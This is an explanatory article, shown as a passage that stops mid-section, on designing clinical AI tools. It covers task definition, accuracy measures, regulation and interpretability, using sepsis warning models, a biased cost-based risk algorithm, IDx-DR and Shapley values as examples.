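# Clinical AI design: defining the task, interpretability and the handoff between algorithm and clinician

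## What do clinicians have to specify before a clinical AI tool is built?

Clinical AI tools are computer programs that use patient data to produce something a health professional would otherwise have to work out, such as a risk estimate, a reading of a scan or a draft note. In the 1970s and 1980s, developers wrote medical knowledge into programs such as MYCIN as explicit rules. The National Academy of Medicine paper *Meeting the Moment* describes how those programs faded from use. Several could not handle the full range of settings and cases, and clinicians had to retype long lists of information because the programs were separate from the hospital's main record system. Most current tools use machine learning, in which a program fits statistical patterns to past cases. Like the older programs, they can still fail because nobody worked out who would use them, when, and for what.

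Most of what clinicians have to specify before a tool is built concerns the clinical task, interpretability and the handoff. The clinical task is the decision or piece of work the tool performs. A design team defines it by the patient group, the inputs, when the tool is used, the output, the user and the resulting action. Interpretability is how well a user can understand what an output means, what it is based on and when it may be wrong. The handoff is the transfer of a case between algorithm and clinician, in either direction, along with its information and responsibility for the next step.

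### A sepsis warning as the working example

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure that follows an infection. At least 1.7 million US adults develop it each year, and at least 350,000 of them die during that hospital stay, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. Early treatment helps, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, also occur in many other conditions. The 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guideline therefore recommends that hospitals screen acutely ill, high-risk patients (Guideline Central, 2026). Many hospitals already screen with a bedside check, often by a nurse, and any new tool has to improve on that. *Impact of manual sepsis screening in hospitalized adult patients* describes these checks as widespread, either alone or alongside automated alerts.

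A request to "warn us about sepsis" does not define a task precisely enough to build a tool. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized two tools that both concern sepsis within 24 hours but do quite different jobs. The clearance for the newer one compares them (FDA, 2026). Sepsis ImmunoScore runs once, after a clinician suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture (a laboratory test for microbes in the blood). It uses up to 22 inputs and returns a risk score and one of four risk categories. Bayesian Health's Sepsis Flagging Device monitors every adult from arrival onwards, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. It uses 115 inputs and raises a flag that reads "Sepsis Risk High".

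The choice between these tasks largely determines who acts. The ImmunoScore result goes back to a clinician who is already asking the question. The flag may concern a patient nobody was worried about, and it may reach a nurse or doctor who is thinking about someone else.

The choice of who acts on the tool's output determines what that person must understand. A doctor who already suspects a condition needs to know how much a given result category should raise or lower that suspicion. Someone who receives an unprompted flag needs to know what in the record triggered it and how often such flags are wrong. Bayesian Health's display therefore lists clinical factors that may have contributed to the flag. In its order on sepsis software, FDA (2024) requires manufacturers to show outputs alongside the information needed to interpret them, to demonstrate that the intended users can interpret results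 correctly where they work, and to state on the label where the tool may underperform.

The task and the user together determine what information the handoff must include. A score that a doctor requested needs little explanation. An unprompted flag needs a named recipient, a time, the findings behind it and some indication of who should look next. An alert that summons a team from elsewhere must include far more, because the team doesn't know the patient as well as the nurse who has been there all shift. A false alarm also wastes more of the hospital's resources. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of an alert that automatically activated the hospital's rapid response team. Team call-outs rose and inpatient deaths fell, but this association cannot show that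 the alert caused the fall in deaths.

### Why the decisions go to clinicians

The common alternative is to obtain a large set of records or scans, train a model on whatever outcome the set happens to contain, and look for a use afterwards. *A Systematic Review and Implementation Guidelines of Multimodal Foundation Models* warns that a model built this way can score well and still have no clear clinical application. It recommends that clinicians first name the need, then the inputs the task requires, then the action that goes with the output, so that developers can estimate the net benefit of acting on it. In a JAMA Viewpoint quoted at length by Healthcare Innovation (2024) in *Researchers*, Manesh Patel, Suresh Balu and Michael Pencina of Duke University similarly argued for starting from the clinical indication, as one would for a drug, and judging the evidence the way guideline committees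 judge treatments. An intensive-care physician interviewed for *Building a house without foundations?* said of technically impressive apps that "no doctors were asked what they wanted."

In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. Earlier research on admitted patients, cited in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found that it caught 33% of sepsis cases at standard settings. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list possible reasons, including the use of antibiotics as an input. Antibiotic orders are easy to find in the record and predict sepsis, but they usually mean that a clinician already suspects infection, so a warning that depends on them tends to come late. Lu, Chang and colleagues (2021),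 in *Deploying clinical machine learning?*, define the task better, saying that a sepsis tool should find the cases clinicians miss, early enough for treatment to make a difference.

All this is expert opinion backed by examples of failure, which is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. It does explain the three roles clinicians play, as client, tester and user. The client states the need and the action. The tester checks the data, the reference labels (the recorded outcomes or expert judgements a model learns to match) and the results. The user works with the finished tool on shift and finds out what it disrupts. *The current status of artificial intelligence in medicine* calls the roles client, designer and evaluator, and its designer does much of the tester's work described here. In one of its examples, an ultrasound artefact makes a single tumour appear on both sides of the diaphragm,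 and an algorithm might count it as two. *Artificial intelligence research in radiation oncology* adds the job of working out, with data scientists, why a model underperforms.

Developers often bring clinicians in after the client's decisions have been made. *Inclusion of Clinicians in the Development and Evaluation of Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (Tulk Jesso, Kelliher and colleagues, 2022) reviewed how teams consulted clinicians, and *Navigating AI* reports that 19 of 24 design studies did so in the later stages.

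### What clinicians cannot supply alone

Lu and colleagues interviewed seven people at a clinical data science centre in Boston and recorded who raised which topics. The radiologist and the neurologist both asked for a clinical champion on every project and for studies with real users. Other staff also raised clinical concerns. The project manager raised the need to find out where clinical work is painful, and the software engineer raised how results fit into the workflow, including which of them belong in the patient's record. The paper credits a machine-learning scientist with the topic of meaningful metrics, under which it mentions finding the sepsis cases that clinicians miss. Seven interviews at one centre prove little about professions in general, but they are some evidence against leaving the whole specification to doctors.

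Epic's second sepsis model, released in 2022, gives unreliable scores during the first hour of a visit until a complete blood count comes back, so Epic advises disregarding those early scores. Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases because the patients met the criteria before the model's scores were usable. Doctors have to rely on the developer to disclose this limit and on the people who run the hospital to know how quickly its laboratory returns a blood count.

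Nurses know how many extra checks they can fit into a shift, and Wong and colleagues suggest bedside nurse screens as one way to sort true alarms from false. Managers decide whether anyone has time to respond and whether the hospital can pay. Patients have less to say about a background risk score than about a program that questions them directly. With that kind of program, *The current status of artificial intelligence in medicine* suggests that patients' real question may be "Do I want this machine to understand me?" *Ethical and practical challenges of generative AI in healthcare and proposed solutions* recommends that developers test tools with patients as well as practitioners.

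### Accuracy in 1,000 patients

Whoever writes the specification has to say how many errors of each kind are tolerable, and that takes a few standard measures. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran Epic's second model silently, with no alerts reaching staff, across 31,951 hospital visits in the Boston area. Sepsis developed in 3.3% of them. Scaled to 1,000 patients, their results look like this:

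| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert (score of 25 or more) | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| No alert | 13 | 847 | 860 |
| Total | 33 | 967 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the tool flags, here 20 of 33, or about 62%. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it doesn't flag, 847 of 967, or about 88%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are right, 20 of 140, or about 14%. Staff experience this last number day to day, and it depends heavily on how common sepsis is. Among the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, MetroHealth in Cleveland had a specificity of 96% and Oregon Health & Science University had 88%. Yet a larger share of Oregon's alerts were right (26% against 20%) because its patients developed sepsis more than three times as often.

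The decision threshold is the score at which the tool raises an alert. Lowering it would catch some of the 13 missed patients but add to the 120 false alarms. Every setting involves this trade-off, so choosing one requires a judgement about harm and workload. Thresholds also don't transfer well between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37, even though each site had tuned the model to its own past patients.

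Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them develop the condition. Epic's score is not an absolute probability, as Tuttle and colleagues point out. Because it runs from 0 to 100 and looks like a percentage, a nurse could misread a score of 25 as a one-in-four chance.

The table also makes the tool look better than it is, because it counts each patient once while the model issues a new score every 15 minutes. When Tuttle and colleagues judged each prediction separately by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the positive predictive value fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours spares staff some alerts, but in their simulation it left the model barely better than chance at telling patients apart, probably because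 an early false alert muted a later true one.

How many alerts are acceptable depends on what staff must do in response to each one. Wong and colleagues calculate that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for every one followed by sepsis within 12 hours, or 4 to 8 if sepsis at any later point in the stay counts. The higher ratio is hard to justify if every alert calls a doctor to the bedside, but the lower one may be acceptable if an alert just adds a name to a watchlist.

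### The roles a tool can take

A second reader examines the same material as the clinician, so that each can catch what the other misses. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, cites software for detecting bleeding in the skull that worked best as a second reader alongside radiologists. A triage tool sets the order in which people look at cases, or who looks at them. Hospitals use such tools for suspected stroke, and researchers judge them mainly by time saved. An adviser offers an estimate or recommendation about one patient and leaves the decision to the clinician, as both FDA-cleared sepsis tools do. A tool that decides alone issues a patient's result without a clinician reviewing it. IDx-DR, which diagnoses diabetic eye disease, is an established example, and Medicare has had a billing code for it since 2020.

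The specification should state the tool's role, since one model can fill several. A sepsis score can set the order of a nurse's round, prompt a doctor or call the response team directly. Each of these uses gives it more autonomy than the last, meaning it may do more without a clinician authorising that case. Strong and colleagues classify the roles slightly differently, with a separate "propose-and-verify" group for software whose drafts a person checks and signs. They found favourable results in 121 of the 140 studies but warn against reading that as a success rate, because many of the studies took place in controlled settings and few measured what happened to patients.

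### Three kinds of system

Prediction models use data from the patient record to estimate the risk of a future or hidden event. Epic's sepsis model, a typical example, combines 66 features through a large set of decision trees and was running for 731 hospitals by August 2025. Evidence that sepsis warnings save lives is encouraging but uneven. NIHR's *Digital Sepsis Alert* reports a 14% relative reduction in hospital deaths among patients flagged by a London alert. CIDRAP cites a study of the system behind Bayesian Health's device in which patients with sepsis were 18% less likely to die when clinicians acted on its alerts. That comparison reflects the clinicians' response as much as the model's performance, and patients who get a quick response may differ from those who do not. *Impact of manual sepsis screening in hospitalized adult patients* describes the wider evidence on automated screening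 as inconsistent.

Image readers find, measure or classify features in scans, photographs and tissue samples. Radiology has more FDA-authorised AI tools than any other specialty, including HeartFlow's software, which builds a three-dimensional model of the heart's vessels from CT scans to help detect blocked arteries. The Digital Medicine Society's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026) reports that AI-supported stroke imaging doubled the rate of thrombectomy, the removal of a clot from a blocked artery, across 26 NHS hospitals. Unlike a sepsis score, an image reader often has a convenient time to run, when the scan arrives, and a natural way to show what it found, by marking the place on the image.

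Language-model systems produce text, and the limits of their tasks are the hardest to specify. The most familiar ones listen to a consultation and draft the note. In pilots they cut documentation time by 31 to 47%, according to the Digital Medicine Society, but they can also put factual errors into the record. Others answer questions about a patient's chart, as at Stanford Health Care, where thousands of clinicians and patients use them. Newer systems work through a case in steps, generating hypotheses, suggesting tests and proposing a plan. The 1,000-patient table does not fit such output well, because a plan can be right in most of its parts and dangerous in one. An early mistake can also lead to a plan that reads coherently but is clinically wrong, and a clinician who sees only the finished plan may be unable to spot it.

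## How precisely must the clinical task be defined?

A task definition is precise enough when two people who read it would agree on which patients it covers, when the tool runs, what counts as a right answer and what someone does next. A request to "find our high-risk patients" leaves all of that open, and a developer will tend to fill the gaps with whatever the data set makes easy. The problem can be hard to spot, because a model that predicts a badly chosen target very well will still do well on accuracy tests.

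### The elements of a definition

In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) requires manufacturers to write an intended purpose statement for any software that counts as a medical device. The MHRA's *Writing an intended purpose statement for software medical devices* lists four elements: the device's structure and function, the intended population, the intended user and the intended use environment. A design team needs more detail, so the table breaks the task into nine elements, using an invented sepsis warning as the example, and shows where each fits in the UK statement.

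| Element | Example: a sepsis warning for hospital wards | Place in the UK statement |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults on general wards, except those already on antibiotics for a suspected infection or receiving end-of-life care | Intended population |
| Inputs | Age, vital signs and blood results, but no antibiotic or culture orders | Structure and function |
| Moment | Every hour, starting when the first complete blood count comes back | None by name |
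| Reference label | Infection with new organ failure, dated by two doctors from the chart | None |
| Output | A flag with the findings behind it, no flag, or "not enough data" | Structure and function |
| User | The nurse in charge of the shift | Intended user |
| Setting | Wards where a doctor can attend within 30 minutes | Intended use environment |
| Action | A bedside check within 15 minutes, then a call to the doctor or a recorded dismissal | None by name |
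| Comparison | The screening that ward nurses already do | None |

Deciding which patients to exclude needs as much thought as deciding which to include. Leaving out patients who are already on antibiotics removes alerts that can't help anyone, and leaving out patients at the end of life avoids prompting treatment they may not want. The hospital still needs another way to monitor the patients it excludes.

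Every input has to exist when the tool runs. Developers train on finished records, though, which show a blood result that took three hours to come back alongside the temperature taken on arrival. An input can also reflect the decision that the tool is meant to prompt, as antibiotic orders did in Epic's first sepsis model.

A reference label can differ from what the product's name suggests. For instance, a sepsis label taken from billing codes reflects what the hospital charged for and does not reliably show when the sepsis began.

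The output, user, setting and action have to fit together. A flag that requires a bedside check within 15 minutes is little use on a ward where one nurse covers 30 patients at night. If the team can't name an action that should follow an output, it should probably drop the output. On a ward where nurses already screen everyone, the tool should be judged by how many cases it finds that the nurses miss, and how many extra checks that takes.

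In the UK, the intended purpose statement determines whether a product is a medical device, its risk class and what evidence the manufacturer must produce. MHRA's *Crafting an intended purpose* (2023) says that a well-written statement should let a reader work out the risk level and the evidence needed. The agency leaves the amount of detail to the developer but interprets each element as broadly as possible, so a statement that only names "adults" would presumably call for evidence covering all adults. Under UK law, the labelling, instructions and promotional material also define the intended use, so promising earlier diagnosis in a brochure can widen the task. If the purpose changes, the manufacturer has to update the statement and the evidence, and may need a new assessment.

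A manufacturer could meet all these requirements and still train the model on a label that measures the wrong thing.

### A label that measured spending

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing time and easier access to appointments. Places are limited, so health systems use software to help choose who gets one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used product. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs. Its label was the total cost of each patient's care over the following year, which is easy to obtain from insurance claims.

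The researchers compared how ill Black and White patients with the same risk score were, using records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large teaching hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. The researchers calculated that the Black share of the automatically identified group would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5% if equally ill patients had been equally likely to be identified.

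The model predicted cost, as its developers had trained it to do, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But Black patients generated about $1,800 less in spending per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because people who have trouble getting care have lower medical bills. Race was not an input, so removing it could not have fixed the problem, and testing the model's accuracy against the cost label would have revealed little wrong.

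Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same data with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own national data on 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost. The new label cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

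A count of chronic conditions is also flawed, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on file. But it is much closer to what the programme's staff want to know, and a developer could have learned this by asking them before training the model.

### A warning that often came after the doctor

Epic's first sepsis model is an example of poorly timed prediction. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) looked back at 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or about 7%. The researchers set the alert threshold at 6, within the range Epic recommended.

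In this study, Epic's model caught only 33% of sepsis cases and flagged 18% of all hospitalised patients. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) still use those two figures as a leading example of an algorithm failing in real use, in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, meaning it had a 63% chance of scoring a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would get 0.5, and Epic's documents had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

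Epic replied at the time that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a response team that wants to flag many patients, and that hospitals were meant to tune the model before using it. The right threshold does depend on the action it triggers. But a low threshold should catch more cases, and at this one the model still missed two-thirds.

Timing can also make such a model look better than it is. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at noon and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. The orders enter the record, the score rises at 12:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at four o'clock. A study that compares the score with the formal criteria will credit the model with nearly four hours' warning, even though the doctor suspected the infection before the score rose.

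Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, used about 77,000 Michigan hospital stays to test whether Epic's model looks more accurate when its evaluation includes scores from after clinicians begin to suspect sepsis. The model had an area under the curve of 0.62 on all scores from before patients met the sepsis criteria, but did about as well as chance on only the scores from before clinicians had shown signs of suspecting sepsis. A task definition can prevent this inflated performance by counting only scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order.

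Epic overhauled the model in 2022. According to the health news site STAT, the company adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset, made the model less reliant on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. The second version caught a larger share of cases in Boston than the first did at Michigan, but the hospitals, thresholds and ways of counting cases differed, so it is uncertain whether the overhaul explains the whole gap.

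### How many alerts can change care?

Even a model with much better figures may change little. Suppose a hospital admits 10,000 patients in a year, of whom 500 (5%) develop sepsis and 9,500 do not. A tool with 80% sensitivity and 85% specificity correctly flags 400 of the 500 and wrongly flags 15% of the 9,500, or 1,425 patients. Of the 1,825 alerts staff receive, 22% are correct.

Suppose half of the 400 true alerts concern patients whom doctors are already treating for sepsis. Only the other 200, or 11% of all alerts, can then change a patient's care. On average, staff would answer five alerts a day to find one patient every two days whose care could change.

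Excluding patients already under treatment would remove 200 redundant alerts without losing any useful ones, but the useful share would rise to only 12% because most alerts are false alarms. Raising specificity to 95% would help far more, cutting false alerts to 475 and raising the useful share to 30%. This assumes that sensitivity doesn't fall, but it usually does when a team simply raises the threshold.

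The Michigan figures from 2021 were much worse than this example. The model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, and 183 of those, about one in 38, involved patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly.

An alert that changes care may still not help the patient, and few manufacturers have published trials that would show whether it does. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for trials linked to all 1,357 AI devices that FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They found registered trials for 34 devices and posted results for 12. Only three trials had a main measure that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or daily functioning. Most of the 34 trials measured diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for these outcomes. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the linked trials.

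The count of three is probably too low. The researchers relied on trial links in FDA's summary pages and automated searches of published papers, so they would have missed unregistered trials and those that FDA's pages don't mention. They also didn't compare AI devices with ordinary ones, so the shortage may not be specific to AI. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, an earlier count that used a different method, also found few randomised trials. It covers 691 devices cleared up to 2023 and lists a randomised trial for six of them.

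How developers define the task may be part of the explanation. An accuracy study needs patients, inputs, a label and an output. A trial of patient outcomes also needs a stated action and a comparison with current care, the two elements a team can most easily leave vague while building a model.

### A test with three possible outputs

IDx-DR, the autonomous eye test from the previous section, has a very narrowly defined task. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause people with diabetes to lose vision before they notice any symptoms. FDA authorised it in 2018 only for adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The agency advised against using it in pregnancy, when the disease can progress very quickly, and in people with persistent vision loss or floaters or a history of laser treatment, surgery or injections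 in the eye.

The input is two photographs of each eye from one model of camera. The user is a member of staff in a primary-care office. There are three outputs, each with its own action:

- If the test detects more than mild retinopathy, the office refers the patient to an eye specialist.
- If it does not, the patient comes back for another test in 12 months.
- If the images are insufficient, staff take them again and refer the patient if that fails.

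Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) reported the pivotal trial, the main study supporting authorisation, in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They enrolled 900 people at ten primary-care sites. The people taking the photographs had no experience of eye imaging and got four hours of training. An independent reading centre set the reference label by grading the disease from wider photographs and a scan of the retina's layers, which gave its graders more information than the algorithm had.

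The test's sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, above the researchers' preset minimum targets of 85% and 82.5%. It produced a result for 96.1% of patients whose eyes the reading centre could grade. The accuracy figures exclude people without a usable result, so the third output, "no usable result", needs its own action.

A definition this tight lets developers say in advance what would count as failure, and it makes a test without a doctor's review defensible. But it also leaves out other eye diseases, such as glaucoma, so a patient with a negative IDx-DR result could wrongly conclude that their eyes are healthy. And the trial measured accuracy, not how many people went to the specialist or kept their sight as a result.

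### Tools whose users can ask anything

Language models have no such limits. A user can describe chest pain, paste in a blood result and then ask whether to stop taking a tablet. The same question can also get different answers at different times. At a 2024 FDA advisory committee meeting, Aldo Badano, who heads an FDA research division for imaging and software, said one of the agency's scientific challenges was defining intended use when inputs and outputs are open-ended, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society.

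In MHRA's AI Airlock programme, companies and regulators work through problems like this using real products. On 5 February 2026, MHRA held a workshop on scope with people from industry, the NHS, universities and patient groups. *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records the discussion, which centred on two companies. The conclusions are the delegates' opinions, which MHRA has not adopted as policy.

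Numan, a digital healthcare provider, presents its AI health coach, Nu, as a wellness tool, which keeps it outside medical device regulation, but the company planned to add personalised explanations of blood test results. Delegates thought Nu would approach the boundary of regulation once it used someone's medical data to manage, diagnose or treat a condition, or once Numan claimed it could.

Delegates found that boundary hard to draw in practice. Under current rules, they couldn't say whether telling users they are anaemic, rather than that they have low iron, counts as a direct diagnosis. Context also matters. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is normally lifestyle advice, but they felt it could be medical advice for someone taking obesity medication.

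TORTUS makes software that listens to consultations and drafts notes and letters. The company has declared it a Class I device, the lowest risk class. It is hard to say where documentation becomes decision support. If a doctor mentions a cough and a fever and the draft note reads "likely pneumonia", the software has arguably offered a diagnosis. Delegates also pointed out that tighter links to the patient record could make errors more serious, and that a mistake about allergies could matter more than other mistakes in a summary. They worried that clinicians who find the notes reliable will stop checking them, although the tool's intended purpose assumes they will.

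The delegates' distinction between "You have this disease" and "You may have this disease" looks weak. They tended to treat only the first as the output of a medical device, because the softer wording leaves the decision to the user. Yet the same report notes that, for products aimed at the public, even an indicative diagnosis may count as direct diagnosis. A developer could also add "may" to every answer without much effect on what patients do next.

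The delegates thought a disclaimer such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice" is not enough to keep a product outside regulation, and that whether to regulate it should depend on what it does and the risks it poses. They recommended building limits into the software, such as answering only a predefined set of requests or telling the user to seek professional help when a message suggests high risk.

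If strict limits make a regulated tool unhelpful, people can turn to a general chatbot that has none. The delegates proposed that unregulated models stop giving medical advice, but no product team can bring that about on its own. A team can write three lists, with test cases for each: requests the tool should answer, requests it should refuse, and requests that should send the user to a person.

### FDA's proposal to test competence

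In the US, FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper released in August 2026, starts from the same difficulty. Regulators have usually tested software on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs. Generative AI may have too many possible inputs and outputs for that to be practical, the agency notes in a passage quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). FDA is therefore considering an approach modelled loosely on how medicine examines and licenses doctors, since medical schools don't test students on every case they might meet.

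The approach has two stages. The first is benchmarking, a kind of exam covering clinical knowledge, analysis, safety behaviour, communication and generalisability (Digital Health Insights, *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices*, 2026). Safety behaviour includes recognising a dangerous situation and passing it to a person. The second stage is clinical confirmation. Depending on the risk, this could involve running the device on past patients' data, running it silently alongside clinicians, having it interview actors trained to play patients, or carrying out a prospective study. FDA would examine the finished product as users encounter it, rather than the general-purpose model underneath.

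How much testing a device needs would depend on how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) contrasts a risk score for future heart disease with an instruction to go to an emergency department. Software that renews prescriptions, as in a pilot in Utah, would be more autonomous.

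FDA also has to decide what a device should be compared with. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes two options, a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". These standards could differ greatly, because a panel's consensus can correct mistakes that a typical doctor working alone would make. The choice also depends on the task. If a tool advises a doctor, the fairest test may be to compare the doctor's performance with and without it. If the patient would otherwise wait weeks to see anyone, neither of FDA's two options describes current care.

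The proposal has drawn more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers, objects to the idea of general "competency". In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it asks FDA to test specific tasks instead, such as gathering information from a patient or recognising when to escalate. FDA would also judge the device against its intended use, so the two positions partly overlap.

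The Chamber still has a point about what a pass might imply. In 2023 an early version of ChatGPT reached a passing score on the US medical licensing exam, and headlines predicted the end of human doctors. But a doctor who passes that exam must also complete supervised practice, and the score alone is much weaker evidence of how a program will handle a frightened patient who leaves out important details. FDA's second stage is meant to cover that gap, and whether it does will depend on how demanding it is.

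Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that FDA's paper doesn't discuss how to write design inputs, the written requirements that a product must meet, for a device whose outputs vary. Manufacturers are supposed to derive their pass marks from these requirements. Lenz says this question should arguably come before any discussion of risk or testing. That seems right, because an exam can only show that a tool is fit for its task if someone has already written down what the task is and which errors would be unacceptable.

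Lawyers at Covington note in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the agency also doesn't say which generative functions count as devices, a question its separate guidance on decision-support software only partly covers, or how much evidence each level of risk would require. Other legal experts question whether FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. Provider groups want developers held responsible for how the devices perform, Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*.

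FDA is also asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That would make a precise definition more important, since a hospital can only notice a tool drifting outside its task if it knows where the task ends. For now the proposal has no regulatory force, and Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI.

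## What must a clinician be able to understand about an output?

With a precise task definition, a hospital knows what a tool is for, but a nurse who sees a sepsis flag has to decide whether to act on that particular flag. It is useful to separate facts about the tool, facts about the output, and reasons for the output, because a product can supply any one of these without the others. Product brochures and regulations often use "transparency" or "explainability" for all of them.

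| What the clinician learns | Clinical question | Example for a sepsis flag |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the tool: purpose, training patients, tested accuracy, known failures | Should I use this tool for a patient like mine? | The developer tested it on adults on general wards, where one flag in seven was right. Nobody has tested it in pregnancy. |
| Facts about this output: probability, uncertainty, missing inputs | How much weight does this result deserve? | The risk is 14%, with a plausible range of 8% to 22%. There is no lactate result, and the last blood pressure is six hours old. |
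| Reasons for this output | What in this patient produced it, and do I know something the tool doesn't? | A fast heartbeat accounts for most of the rise in risk. |

Staff can learn most facts about the tool once, in training, as they would for any other equipment. These facts determine whether the explanation of an individual output is worth reading. For example, a list of reasons for a child's score means little if the developer trained the model only on adults.

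Facts about the output change with every patient, so they have to be on the screen. Missing inputs are easy to overlook because some models fill a gap with a typical value, which makes a patient whose lactate was never measured look like one whose lactate is normal. (Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen.) A risk estimate of 14% can be based on thousands of similar past patients or on a dozen. A range around the estimate shows the difference, provided someone has checked that the true rate falls inside such ranges as often as it should.

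Reasons let clinicians take into account information the model lacked. If heart rate is the main reason for a flag and the patient has just walked back from physiotherapy, the nurse can measure it again in ten minutes. But reasons are the hardest of the three to give accurately, because many models combine their inputs in ways nobody can follow. Developers have several methods for producing reasons.

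### Models that a person can read

Some models, which researchers call inherently interpretable, need no separate explanation. One example is qSOFA, a bedside score for patients with a suspected infection. It gives one point each for 22 or more breaths a minute, a systolic blood pressure of 100 mmHg or lower, and an altered mental state. A score of two or more signals a higher risk of death. Anyone can recompute the score and see why it changed. A generalised additive model is more flexible. It fits a separate curve for each input, showing how the risk rises or falls across that input's range, and adds up the contributions.

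*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) used an extended version of this method to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. The model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals tended to send pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home could have withheld the care that kept those patients alive. A standard accuracy test would not have exposed the problem, since patients with asthma also did well in the test records.

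The model showed the asthma effect but not its cause. People who knew how hospitals treat asthma had to work that out, and a less careful reader might have concluded that asthma protects the lungs. The model also becomes harder to read as more inputs are added. When two inputs usually move together, such as two blood tests of kidney function, the model can divide their joint effect between them almost arbitrarily, so either curve may mislead when read alone.

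### Feature attribution

For a model that nobody can read directly, developers often calculate how much each input contributed to a particular output. The best-known method borrows a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a team among its players. Here the inputs are the players and the prediction is the winnings. The Shapley value of input i is:

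φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In this formula, n is the number of inputs, S is a group of inputs that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of inputs in that group. The term v(S) is the model's average prediction when it has only those inputs. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when input i is added to the group. The first bracket is a weight, and the sum runs over every possible group. The result is the average change that input i makes across all the orders in which the inputs could be added.

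A sepsis model might have two inputs, heart rate and lactate. With neither, it predicts the ward average of 4%. With this patient's heart rate alone it predicts 10%, with the lactate alone 14%, and with both 30%. Heart rate therefore raises the prediction by 6 percentage points if it is added first and by 16 if it is added after lactate. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 11 points. Lactate raises the prediction by 10 points if it is added first and by 20 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 15 points. The two values sum to 26 points, the full rise from 4% to 30%.

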